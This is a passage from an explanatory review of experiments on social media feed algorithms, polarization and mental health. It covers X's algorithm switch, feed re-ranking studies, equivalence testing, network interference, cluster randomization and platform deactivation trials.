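Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the same index (0.02 SD, P = 0.45). Affective polarization did not change in either direction. People appear to have become more skeptical of aid to Ukraine without coming to dislike Democrats more.

### Did the two switches really differ?

The researchers emphasize that the effect of the algorithm is asymmetric, but one significant result and one null result do not establish that. Two equal effects can easily produce such a pair if one sample is small or unrepresentative by chance. The proper test is whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

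If switching the algorithm off simply undid what switching it on had done, the two effects would be mirror images and would add up to zero. They add up to 0.141 instead. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next, and the published estimates and P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. The groups contain different people, so the standard error of the sum is:

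√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The sum is therefore about 2.9 standard errors from zero (0.141 / 0.049), which corresponds to a P value of about 0.004. The proper test makes chance alone an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry, but it does not identify the cause.

### The accounts people kept following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 15% of the chronological feed and 17% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts barely differed. Posts from news organizations fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, and posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%.

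People who moved to the algorithmic feed saw posts from accounts they had never followed, and some began to follow them. Their likelihood of following conservative activists rose by 0.18 standard deviations, with no significant change for liberal accounts. The new follows also changed their chronological feeds, which show posts from the accounts a person follows. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not moved.

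A longtime user of the algorithm has already built such a list of accounts. Turning the algorithm off leaves the list in place, so the activists she discovered through the algorithm keep appearing in her feed. This would be hysteresis, and it would mean that the Meta experiment could have found no effect even if Facebook's algorithm had changed people's views years earlier.

Because the researchers assigned the feeds at random, two parts of this explanation are well supported: the algorithm caused people to follow more conservative accounts, and it changed their opinions. But the researchers did not assign anyone to follow an account, so they can't show that the new accounts caused the change of opinion. The evidence on following is also thin, since only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed shared their account names.

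A more serious difficulty is that nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the asymmetry comes from comparing two different groups. Users who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated, and they used X more for news. The researchers still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. Most of the chronological users had also probably seen the algorithmic feed before, since it is X's default, so the experiment did not test the effect of first exposure to the algorithm.

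A better test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of people using the chronological feed, then switch it off some weeks later for a random half of them. If the opinions of that half stayed where the algorithm had moved them, the case for hysteresis would be much stronger.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to Facebook. X's algorithm favored conservative content in 2023, and an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might have pushed different users in opposite directions and left the average unchanged. Nobody has published a similar experiment that switched the algorithm on for users of another platform.

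### Rearranging the feed in the browser

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways, so comparing the two provides little evidence about which posts matter. Other researchers have reordered the posts directly, by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. The extension intercepts the feed before it appears, sends it to a server for scoring and displays it in a new order.

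Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

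The study lasted ten days, with three of ordinary use followed by seven of changed feeds. It consisted of two parallel experiments with 1,256 people in total. In one, the extension pushed the hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer, where 0 is very cold and 100 is very warm. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just significant, with confidence intervals from near zero to more than four degrees. Anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but these changes did not appear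 in the survey afterward.

Removing nearly all of the hostile posts and adding about a quarter more had effects of similar size, which is odd. Perhaps a few additional posts from one's own side have an especially strong effect. But the intervals are so wide that the true effects could also be quite different in size. The two experiments do establish the direction. Because removing and adding hostile posts had opposite effects, this is the clearest evidence so far that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents.

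Two findings together suggest that X's ranking should increase affective polarization, but when Gauthier and colleagues compared the ranked and chronological feeds directly, they found no increase. Smitha Milli's audit had found that Twitter's ranked feed contained more hostility toward the other side than the chronological one, and Piccardi and colleagues found that such hostility makes people colder toward the other side. The extra hostility in the ranked feed may be too small to matter, or other content in that feed, such as entertainment, may offset it. Two effects measured separately don't guarantee the combined effect, so it is better to test the combination where possible.

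### Five new rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the browser method on a much larger scale. Its organizers held a competition for feed algorithms that might reduce social conflict, then tested three of the entries and two other algorithms they chose themselves. The experiment ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the 2024 US presidential election.

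Two of the rankings moved posts up if a classifier detected qualities such as compassion or reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The other three brought in new material:

- one replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- one looked for posts that defied political stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician
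- one added stories from 95 reliable news outlets of varying politics.

The drop in affective polarization of about 0.03 SD mentioned earlier is Stray and colleagues' estimate for all five rankings pooled. The ranking that added news and the one that pushed down outrage had the largest estimated drops, about 0.04 SD each, and were the only two with individually significant effects. All five estimates were drops, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranking was better than another.

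The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the headline figures of 9,386 people and six months suggest. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and the researchers counted the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. Only 3,739 completed the final survey, in January 2025, when the new rankings had been running for roughly three to four months. The estimate also draws on a survey from around election day, when three of the five rankings had been running for about a month. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably didn't bias the comparison, but it did make the estimate less precise.

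The result is also fragile. The index combines the feeling thermometer with a question about having friends in each party, and neither part shows an effect that is significant at the 5% level by itself. The thermometer gap between people's own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. Some of the narrowing came from people rating their own party less warmly, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees reported by Piccardi and colleagues, who measured only warmth toward the other party.

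The researchers had also named ten main outcomes in advance. A simple correction for ten tests would require a P value below 0.005, and the P value for the polarization result was about 0.02, so the result would not pass. The vote result from the 2020 Facebook study failed the same kind of test. The reasons to believe the polarization result are that the five rankings agree and that the earlier experiment found an effect in the same direction.

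One less welcome result would pass that stricter test: participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.04 SD), mainly in the groups that received added news or stereotype-defying posts. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. They increased time on X by about 19 seconds a day but reduced time on Facebook by 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12.

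An effect of 0.03 SD is small, but a platform might achieve a larger one. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that journalists and politicians might write differently if a different kind of post reached more people. This is plausible, but experiments on individual volunteers can't test it.

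The same post attributes the contrast with the Meta results to the choice of algorithms. The Meta experiments changed the order of posts, removed reshares or reduced like-minded sources, but none of them selected posts for being constructive. This explanation may well be right, although the Meta experiments may also have missed an effect as small as 0.03 SD.

Even a much larger effect would not have shown that the existing algorithms cause polarization. The new rankings added news and favored constructive posts as well as removing a suspected cause, so they could have reduced polarization that the existing algorithms did not cause. The experiment shows that platforms could do some good by changing their rankings, which matters for policy whether or not the old rankings did any harm.

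### What each design buys and what it costs

An experiment run inside the platform can change the feed on people's phones, where they do most of their scrolling, and can record everything they see. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) rate this design highly for realism, scale and control over the treatment, but poorly for independence, because the company can refuse any study it dislikes. Other researchers can't repeat the work unless the company agrees again.

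Asking people to change a setting is cheap and needs nobody's approval. It also tests a product that millions of people use. However, researchers can compare only the options the platform offers, and they mostly have to rely on participants' own reports that they kept to the assigned feed. Participants also know which feed they have, and X could have changed its algorithm partway through the seven weeks without telling anyone.

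A browser extension lets researchers control the content itself, and participants may not notice the changes. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. But an extension can't change feeds in phone apps, and it has to work quickly on whatever the platform sends. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the software could reorder only the first batch of posts, and had to leave advertisements and uncaptioned videos where they were.

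Recruitment is the other major expense. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people to obtain their sample and spent over $400,000, mostly on finding participants rather than paying them. They believe they temporarily exhausted the American market research industry's supply of participants. People willing to let a stranger's software read their feeds for months may also not respond like everyone else.

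A study that is independent of the platform it examines can still have ties to the industry. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped fund the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and built the classifiers behind two of the five rankings, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. Google owns none of the three platforms in the experiment, so its conflict of interest is milder than Meta's, but it owns YouTube and has an interest in showing that better ranking can solve the problem.

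Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose avoiding some of these compromises by experimenting on open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build feeds for users to choose. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are already building recommender software for Bluesky. Researchers could then test a new ranking without asking permission or relying on a browser extension. But they would be studying Bluesky's users, and would still need Meta's help to learn what Facebook's own algorithm does.

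The table compares the experiments. The attitude results use different measures, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Access | People | Length of change | Change in exposure | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, chronological feed | With Meta | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | On Facebook, over two-thirds more untrustworthy content and less incivility | None detected |
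| Guess and colleagues, no reshares | With Meta | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | Much less political news | None detected; news knowledge fell |
| Nyhan and colleagues | With Meta | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | About a third less from like-minded sources | None detected on eight measures |
| Allcott and colleagues, no political ads | With Meta | About 37,000 on Facebook, 26,000 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Political ads removed | None detected |
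| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | Independent, X setting | 1,206 | 7 weeks | More conservative and activist posts, fewer from news outlets | Policy views 0.12 SD to the right; no change in affective polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | Independent, X setting | 3,759 | 7 weeks | More posts from news outlets; followed accounts unchanged | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | Independent, browser extension on X | 727 | 7 days | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
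| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | Independent, browser extension on X | 529 | 7 days | 23% more hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Independent, browser extension on three platforms | 9,386, of whom 3,739 answered the final survey | About 3 to 4 months by the final survey | Five rankings that reordered, replaced or added posts | Affective polarization down 0.03 SD |

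## What a null result can and cannot rule out

Some readers took the Meta experiments' null results as proof that feeds are harmless, while others blamed the experiments' design. To decide who is right, we need to check which effect sizes the confidence interval still allows, and then whether the study estimated the effect people are arguing about. A precise estimate of a different effect would not resolve the disagreement.

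### Reading the interval

Tan (2026), in *Two Kinds of Nothing*, imagines two studies in a field where effects start to matter at about 0.1. The first has a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04, and the second from −0.45 to 0.48. Both results are null, and both papers might report "no effect". Tan calls the first null bounded because it rules out every effect large enough to matter, and the second vacuous because it rules out almost nothing useful.

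To interpret a null result, a reader needs a threshold, the smallest effect that would matter. It should come from a decision somebody has to make. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a school district that decides, before testing a reading app, that a gain below 0.2 SD would not justify the cost. Thresholds for social media are harder to agree on, because a shift too small for anyone to notice can matter across a whole electorate. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

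Researchers should state the smallest effect they would consider important before they see the results. Otherwise, they can pick a threshold that suits them. Tan points out that researchers who state no threshold still use one. When they call a null result "no effect", they treat every effect size inside the confidence interval as unimportant, however wide the interval is.

An equivalence test formalizes this comparison. In an ordinary test, researchers assume that the effect is zero and check whether the data contradict that. In an equivalence test, they assume that the effect is at least as large as the threshold, and they may call it negligible only if the data contradict that assumption. They run one test for each direction, and both must succeed. If each test uses the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive thresholds.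 The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

A null result can rule out an effect in one direction but not the other. For people who switched X's algorithm off, the published estimate implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.06 SD, where positive numbers mean a shift to the political right. If the smallest shift that matters is 0.1 SD, the effect is negligible in both directions. If the threshold is 0.03 SD, the data rule out a leftward shift that large but not a rightward one.

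Many published null results would fail an equivalence test, which checks whether an estimate can rule out effects as large as a chosen benchmark. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) rechecked the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from top economics journals. Between 37% and 63% of the estimates could not rule out effects as large as his benchmarks.

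### How many people it takes

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of participants. Suppose researchers compare two groups of n people each and measure the outcome in SD. The standard error of the difference is √(2/n). They want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the 5% level, which statisticians call 80% power. For that, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that bad luck drags the estimate below the line only 20% of the time. Solving for n gives:

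n per group = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

A study needs about 1,090 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 SD, the shift seen after X's algorithm was switched on. It needs about 17,400 per group to detect 0.03 SD, the drop in affective polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Showing that an effect is smaller than 0.03 SD takes about 19,000 per group, even if the true effect is zero.

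Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking the same questions before the experiment and adjusting for the answers, since most differences between people existed before it began. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, 17,400 falls to about 6,300.

### What an individual trial leaves out

A larger sample doesn't help if the study estimates the wrong quantity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that most social media trials have this problem when people use them to judge effects on society. The trials assign individuals to conditions, but polarization and the spread of misinformation arise from interactions between people.

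A simple model makes the problem concrete:

outcome = a × own treatment + b × share of contacts treated

Suppose a person's outcome changes by a when they get a new feed and by b when all their contacts get it, with the second effect proportional to the share of contacts who have it. If a platform gives the feed to a random 1% of its users, then on average 1% of each person's contacts have it, in both the treated and control groups. The treated group's outcome changes by a + 0.01b and the control group's by 0.01b, so the difference between them is a. Giving everyone the feed would change the average outcome by a + b. The trial could estimate a perfectly and still provide no information about b.

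The Facebook voting experiment is the best-known attempt to measure both a message's direct effect and its effect through friends. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. The message encouraged them to vote and showed a button for announcing that they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 613,000 randomly chosen users saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records and estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through friends.

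Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message than among those who did not, which is an estimate of a. To estimate b, the researchers compared friends of people who had seen the message with friends of people who had not. Each close friend who had seen it raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.22 points. Across all of a person's close friends, the effect added up to about 1.8 points. The simple comparison between people with and without the message therefore measured less than a fifth of the total effect.

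These figures are well known but uncertain. The 95% interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, and the effect per friend was not far above the 0.17 points that chance alone could have produced. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with 15 million matched users. The direct effect was 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44), and for each person it brought to the polls, about two friends also voted as a result, down from nearly five in 2010. This is good evidence that influence through friends can exceed the direct effect, but even experiments on millions of people leave the size of that influence uncertain.

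### Effects that don't reverse

Even a trial that covered a whole country could miss effects that persist after people stop using a platform, a problem known as hysteresis. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine a study in which longtime users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stop for a week. They would be about as fluent as before, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Many social media trials use the same design, because people who have never used social media are now too rare and too unusual to serve as a control group.

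An effect that reverses slowly is also hard to detect. Suppose that years of use have made people 0.2 SD more hostile, and that 2% of the remaining effect fades each week after they stop. Seven weeks later, their hostility would have fallen by only 0.026 SD. A study that didn't adjust for earlier answers would need more than 22,000 people per group to detect that change, so a smaller one would probably report a null result even though the accumulated effect was nearly eight times as large.

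Because an algorithm's effects may persist after it is removed (hysteresis), trials that remove it are poor evidence about whether it caused harm, but they can still be good evidence about whether removing it would help. Someone deciding whether Facebook should drop its algorithm now needs to know how longtime users would respond. If the damage is permanent, a null result correctly indicates that dropping the algorithm won't undo it.

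### When the recommender learns from the experiment

Short trials can even show an effect in the wrong direction. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look beneficial. In this feedback loop, smoking relieves discomfort that earlier smoking caused. Recommenders create another kind of loop because they learn from the behavior they influence.

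In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied such a loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night scrolling, with short clips of celebrities telling viewers it was time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips higher for a random 10% of users until each had received one. This changed at most one in 400 videos in a typical user's daily feed.

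The campaign backfired. During that week, the treated group's night use was 15% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2% higher. Night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, although the platform had stopped promoting the clips. Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and raised its estimate when they watched the clips. For weeks afterward, it offered the treated group more of the categories that celebrity fans tended to see, such as games and anime, and less news and farming. The treated group also watched a larger share of what the recommender offered, but this increase did not follow the same pattern across categories, which suggests that the recommender had changed more than people's tastes had.

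The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase, but the evidence that it did so through the recommender's learning is indirect. Only 18% of the treated group received a clip, so the effect on those who did must have been remarkably large for a video under 30 seconds long. It is also odd that the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the following weeks, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. A better test would prevent the recommender from learning from the campaign for a random half of the treated users.

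Users in a trial may affect each other's feeds even if they don't know each other, because platforms train their recommenders on everyone's behavior. The treated users' responses can therefore change what the control group sees. Luo and colleagues think this made their own estimates too low. In a trial with a few thousand participants, the recommender still learns almost entirely from people whose feeds have not changed. If a platform changed everyone's feed, the recommender would learn from different behavior and might become a different system within months, an effect that no individual trial can measure.

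### Randomizing whole networks

To estimate a + b, researchers need people whose contacts mostly have the same treatment as they do. Assigning individuals by coin flip rarely produces such people. If someone has ten friends, the chance that all ten end up in the treatment group is 1 in 1,024. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013) proposed dividing a social network into clusters of closely connected people and assigning everyone in a cluster to the same group.

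*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system Facebook built to run trials on clusters of users. Software groups users who are connected or interact often into clusters, and the share of connections that fall inside clusters is called purity. Putting everyone in one cluster would give perfect purity but leave no control group, while clusters of one person would be an ordinary trial. By default, Facebook runs an individual trial and a cluster trial of the same change side by side, so that a difference between their results reveals interference.

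In one such test, Facebook hid most of the emojis that people could use to reply to a friend's story, a type of short-lived post. Viewers sent 24% fewer emoji replies. The individual trial detected no change in the emoji replies that people received on their own stories, because each person's stories had viewers in both groups. The cluster trial found a 6.4% drop. Purity was only about 40%, so people still received many replies from viewers in the other group, and the true effect was probably larger.

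In the model, a cluster trial estimates a + qb, where a is the direct effect, b is the effect through contacts, and q is purity, the share of each person's contacts who are in the same cluster. With a purity of 40%, the trial captures the whole direct effect but only 40% of the effect through contacts.

Randomizing clusters of friends instead of individuals reduces statistical power, because friends resemble one another and a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred strangers. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For clusters of 100 with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about six. The table applies this factor to a direct effect, a, of 0.03 SD. In the second row, the effect through friends, b, is 0.14 SD, which makes the ratio of b to a about the same as in the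 2010 voting experiment.

| Interference | Individual trial estimates | People per group | Cluster trial estimates (40% purity) | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 0.03 SD | 104,000 |
| Strong (b = 0.14 SD) | 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 0.086 SD | 12,600 |

Randomizing clusters instead of individuals takes many more participants when there is no interference between people, but fewer when interference is strong, because the effect being measured is much larger. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (2014) likewise concluded that clustering helps most when friends form tight groups and influence each other strongly.

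Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's academic partners assigned treatments to individuals in the 2020 election experiments, although platforms had long used cluster designs to test their own products. That is a fair criticism of anyone who draws conclusions about society from those experiments. But the participants were volunteers scattered across the country, so a cluster trial would have required whole groups of friends to take part, or Meta to change people's feeds without asking them.

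### The bias can run either way

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems mostly to push estimates toward zero, but accept that they can also cause overestimates. Experiments in online marketplaces have produced clear examples. Facebook tested a change that ranked job listings with few applicants higher. When it assigned the change to individual users, applications to jobs with no previous applicants rose by 72%. When it assigned the change to whole commuting areas, they rose by 50%. In the individual trial, users with the new ranking had applied to some of these jobs first, which left fewer of them for the control group. The estimate from commuting areas was less precise, with a margin of error of 18 percentage points instead of 5. Matching the smaller margin would take about twelve times as many commuting areas, and there are fewer than 20,000 in the world.

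Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, found something similar on Airbnb. In a trial that randomized individual listings, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings, but about a third of that reduction was due to interference. Guests who avoided the more expensive listings could book cheaper ones in the control group, which widened the gap between the groups. If Airbnb had raised fees on all listings, guests would not have had those cheaper alternatives.

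In these marketplaces b had the opposite sign to a because people were competing for something limited, whereas b had the same sign as a for voting, which spreads through encouragement. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' expectation therefore depends on the harms of social media spreading more like voting than like competition for jobs. This is plausible for political hostility, since an angry post prompts angry replies, but less clear for outcomes that depend on attention, which is limited.

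Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe a case on social media where trials overestimated an effect. Trials found that fact-checks written by X's users made people less likely to share false posts. But a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that these fact-checks would barely reduce exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts can spread a post widely before a fact-check appears. Later observational studies confirmed that the fact-checks came too late to reduce engagement much.

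### What could count against a collective effect

If critics can always attribute a null result to collective effects that nobody measured, no individual trial can count against their claim. According to Karrer and colleagues, some Facebook engineers defended their own products in the same way, arguing that a feature with disappointing test results would have done better without interference. The company can now check such claims by running a network experiment. A claim that social media harms society should be open to a similar check.

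Individual nulls already limit how large some collective effects could be. Suppose that a feed changes each person's hostility directly by a, and that people also move by a fraction c of the average change among their contacts. If everyone has the feed, the total change T is:

T = a + cT, so T = a / (1 − c)

Contagion multiplies a direct effect, so it adds nothing if the direct effect is zero. In the 2010 voting experiment, the total effect was about 5.6 times the direct one. If a precise trial rules out direct effects above 0.03 SD, contagion of that strength could produce a total effect of at most 0.17 SD. A total of 0.5 SD would require a multiplier of about 17, far above the estimate from either voting experiment.

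A precise null result rules out large short-run effects on individuals that a change of feed would quickly reverse. It does not rule out direct effects that take years to build up, or effects that bypass users' own reactions to the feed, such as politicians writing angrier posts because the ranking rewards them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that individual trials can help someone decide whether to take a break from social media, because that person's friends would stay on it, just as the participants' friends did.

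A testable claim of collective harm has to specify how the harm spreads, how large it is and how long it takes to develop. If hostility is said to spread between friends, a long trial that randomizes clusters of users, with most friendships falling within clusters, would count against the claim if its confidence interval excluded the predicted effect. If the harm supposedly comes from politicians and publishers adapting to the algorithm, their posts should change after a major change in ranking, and evidence that they didn't would weaken the claim. If the effects are supposedly permanent, randomly chosen newcomers to a feed should gradually diverge from similar people without it. And if a platform changed whole societies, places that got it earlier should generally have changed earlier.

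## Taking people off a platform: the experiments on mental health

Jean Twenge claims that phones and social media have made teenagers more depressed. Experiments that re-rank a feed can't test this claim because it is about whole platforms. Researchers have instead taken people off a platform to see whether they feel better. In a deactivation experiment, they recruit users who are willing to close their accounts for a while, pay a random group to do so, and later ask everyone the same questions about their mood. In a restriction experiment, participants keep their accounts but limit their daily use.

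Both designs estimate the effect of one person leaving a platform or using it less while almost everyone she knows uses it as much as before. Felton (2026) calls this a local intervention and points out that critics of social media are concerned with a global one, its mass adoption by American teenagers.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

The economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues ran the largest early experiment of this kind in the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and published it in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited 2,897 participants through advertisements shown to 1.9 million Facebook users. Those who left Facebook reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group's, with larger gains among people who had felt worse at the start. The people who left also knew less about the news and held less polarized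 views on political issues.

Before the 2020 election, two of the same economists repeated the experiment on a much larger scale with Meta's help. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of the users on each platform $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and everyone else $25 to stay off for the first week. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform. All the participants knew they were in a deactivation study, so the two groups' expectations were more similar than if only one had left.

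*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported the political results. People who left either platform took part less in politics, and the drop was mainly in online participation. Those who left Facebook seem to have known less general news, but may also have believed less misinformation. The effects on polarization, turnout and trust in the election were precisely estimated and close to zero, so the drop in issue polarization found in the 2018 experiment did not reappear.

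The results on mood came a year later. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, combined three survey questions about how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. Leaving Facebook improved this index by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. These are estimates of the effect of staying off completely, which not everyone did. On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. To adjust for this, the researchers in effect calculated:

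effect of quitting = difference between assigned groups / difference in use

For Facebook, the difference in use was 0.871 (1 would mean that everyone paid to leave stayed away completely), so the intention-to-treat effect was about 0.052 SD.

The published figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about 0.03 to 0.09 SD for Facebook and 0.01 to 0.07 SD for Instagram, which rule out an average benefit as large as 0.1 SD from five more weeks away. Only the Facebook result remained significant when the researchers corrected for all 61 outcomes in the project. The average change was equivalent to about 4% of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by about 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had roughly a fifth of that effect.

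Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group of men or women. This fits the public worry about Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and a test of whether the groups differed gave a P value of 0.062. On Facebook, the gains were larger among people over 35. The finding about young women is too uncertain to settle anything by itself, but it is a good reason to run a trial designed to test it.

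Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. It also left out anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stay away, who may have been the people most attached to the platforms.

### What people do instead

About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only nine fewer minutes a day on their phones overall. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and used all of that time on other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsing. If these do about as much harm as Instagram, a trial that removes only Instagram will find almost no effect, however harmful they all are.

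Restriction experiments often cover several apps at once, which reduces this problem, but they depend on people keeping to their limits. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments with more than 870 young adults. Researchers told some of them to stay under 30 or 60 minutes a day. Those participants' mental health did not improve, but the vast majority of them exceeded the limit. The experiments are therefore good evidence that telling people to cut down doesn't help much, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they did.

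### Trials outside the United States

Experiments in other countries have mostly found similar effects on mood. A French trial with 1,955 people around the 2022 presidential election found a slightly larger gain than the 2020 American trial found for Facebook. Nejla Ašimović and colleagues randomly assigned 556 Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave the platform or stay on it during a week of genocide commemoration in 2019. Those who left reported somewhat better well-being than those who stayed but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, a lower opinion of other ethnic groups. Leaving Facebook might have a different effect in a divided country, where the platform may be one of the few places people meet members of other ethnic groups.

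A much larger test is under way. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week experiment with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. The team will measure well-being, news knowledge, exposure to online hostility and attitudes toward other groups. *Nature* reviewed the plan and provisionally accepted the paper before the main data collection, so it can't reject the paper for a null result. The team scheduled data collection throughout 2026 and has not published results. It is also withholding the findings from its three-country pilot because it plans to ask experts and the public to predict the outcome.

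### Why the meta-analyses disagree

In a 2024 meta-analysis, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled the results of 27 experiments on social media and found an average benefit of 0.088 SD from using it less, with a 95% interval from −0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the effect was no different from zero and that this undermined the causal claims of Twenge and of the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

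Ferguson had said in advance that he would treat effects below 0.21 SD as too small to matter, and the whole interval lies below that threshold. He could therefore have claimed that the average effect in these experiments was small by his standard. The claim of no effect goes too far, because the benefit that Allcott and his colleagues found in 2018 is almost exactly the same size as his average.

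Haidt's collaborators criticized Ferguson's data in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, published on After Babel. For one of the 27 experiments, Ferguson had compared people using social media with people who had to sit alone in a room for half an hour doing nothing. Doing nothing was unpleasant, which made social media look beneficial. Correcting that effect alone moved the average to 0.106 SD, which was just statistically significant. Correcting several other errors and dropping two studies moved it to 0.146 SD.

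The choice of studies and outcomes affected the result more than the errors did. Seven of Ferguson's experiments exposed people to social media, usually briefly, instead of asking them to use less of it. He also averaged loneliness, self-esteem, life satisfaction and depression into a single score for each study. When After Babel kept only the 11 studies that measured depression or anxiety, all of which lasted at least a week, the average effect rose to 0.26 SD. That figure still used Ferguson's combined scores, and the analyst who calculated it conceded that such scores were very weak evidence about mental health.

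The critics also blamed withdrawal, because pooling short and long trials will cancel out a real benefit if heavy users feel worse for the first few days without social media and better later. *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) divided Ferguson's reduction studies by length. Trials shorter than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, while trials of a week or more improved it by 0.156 SD.

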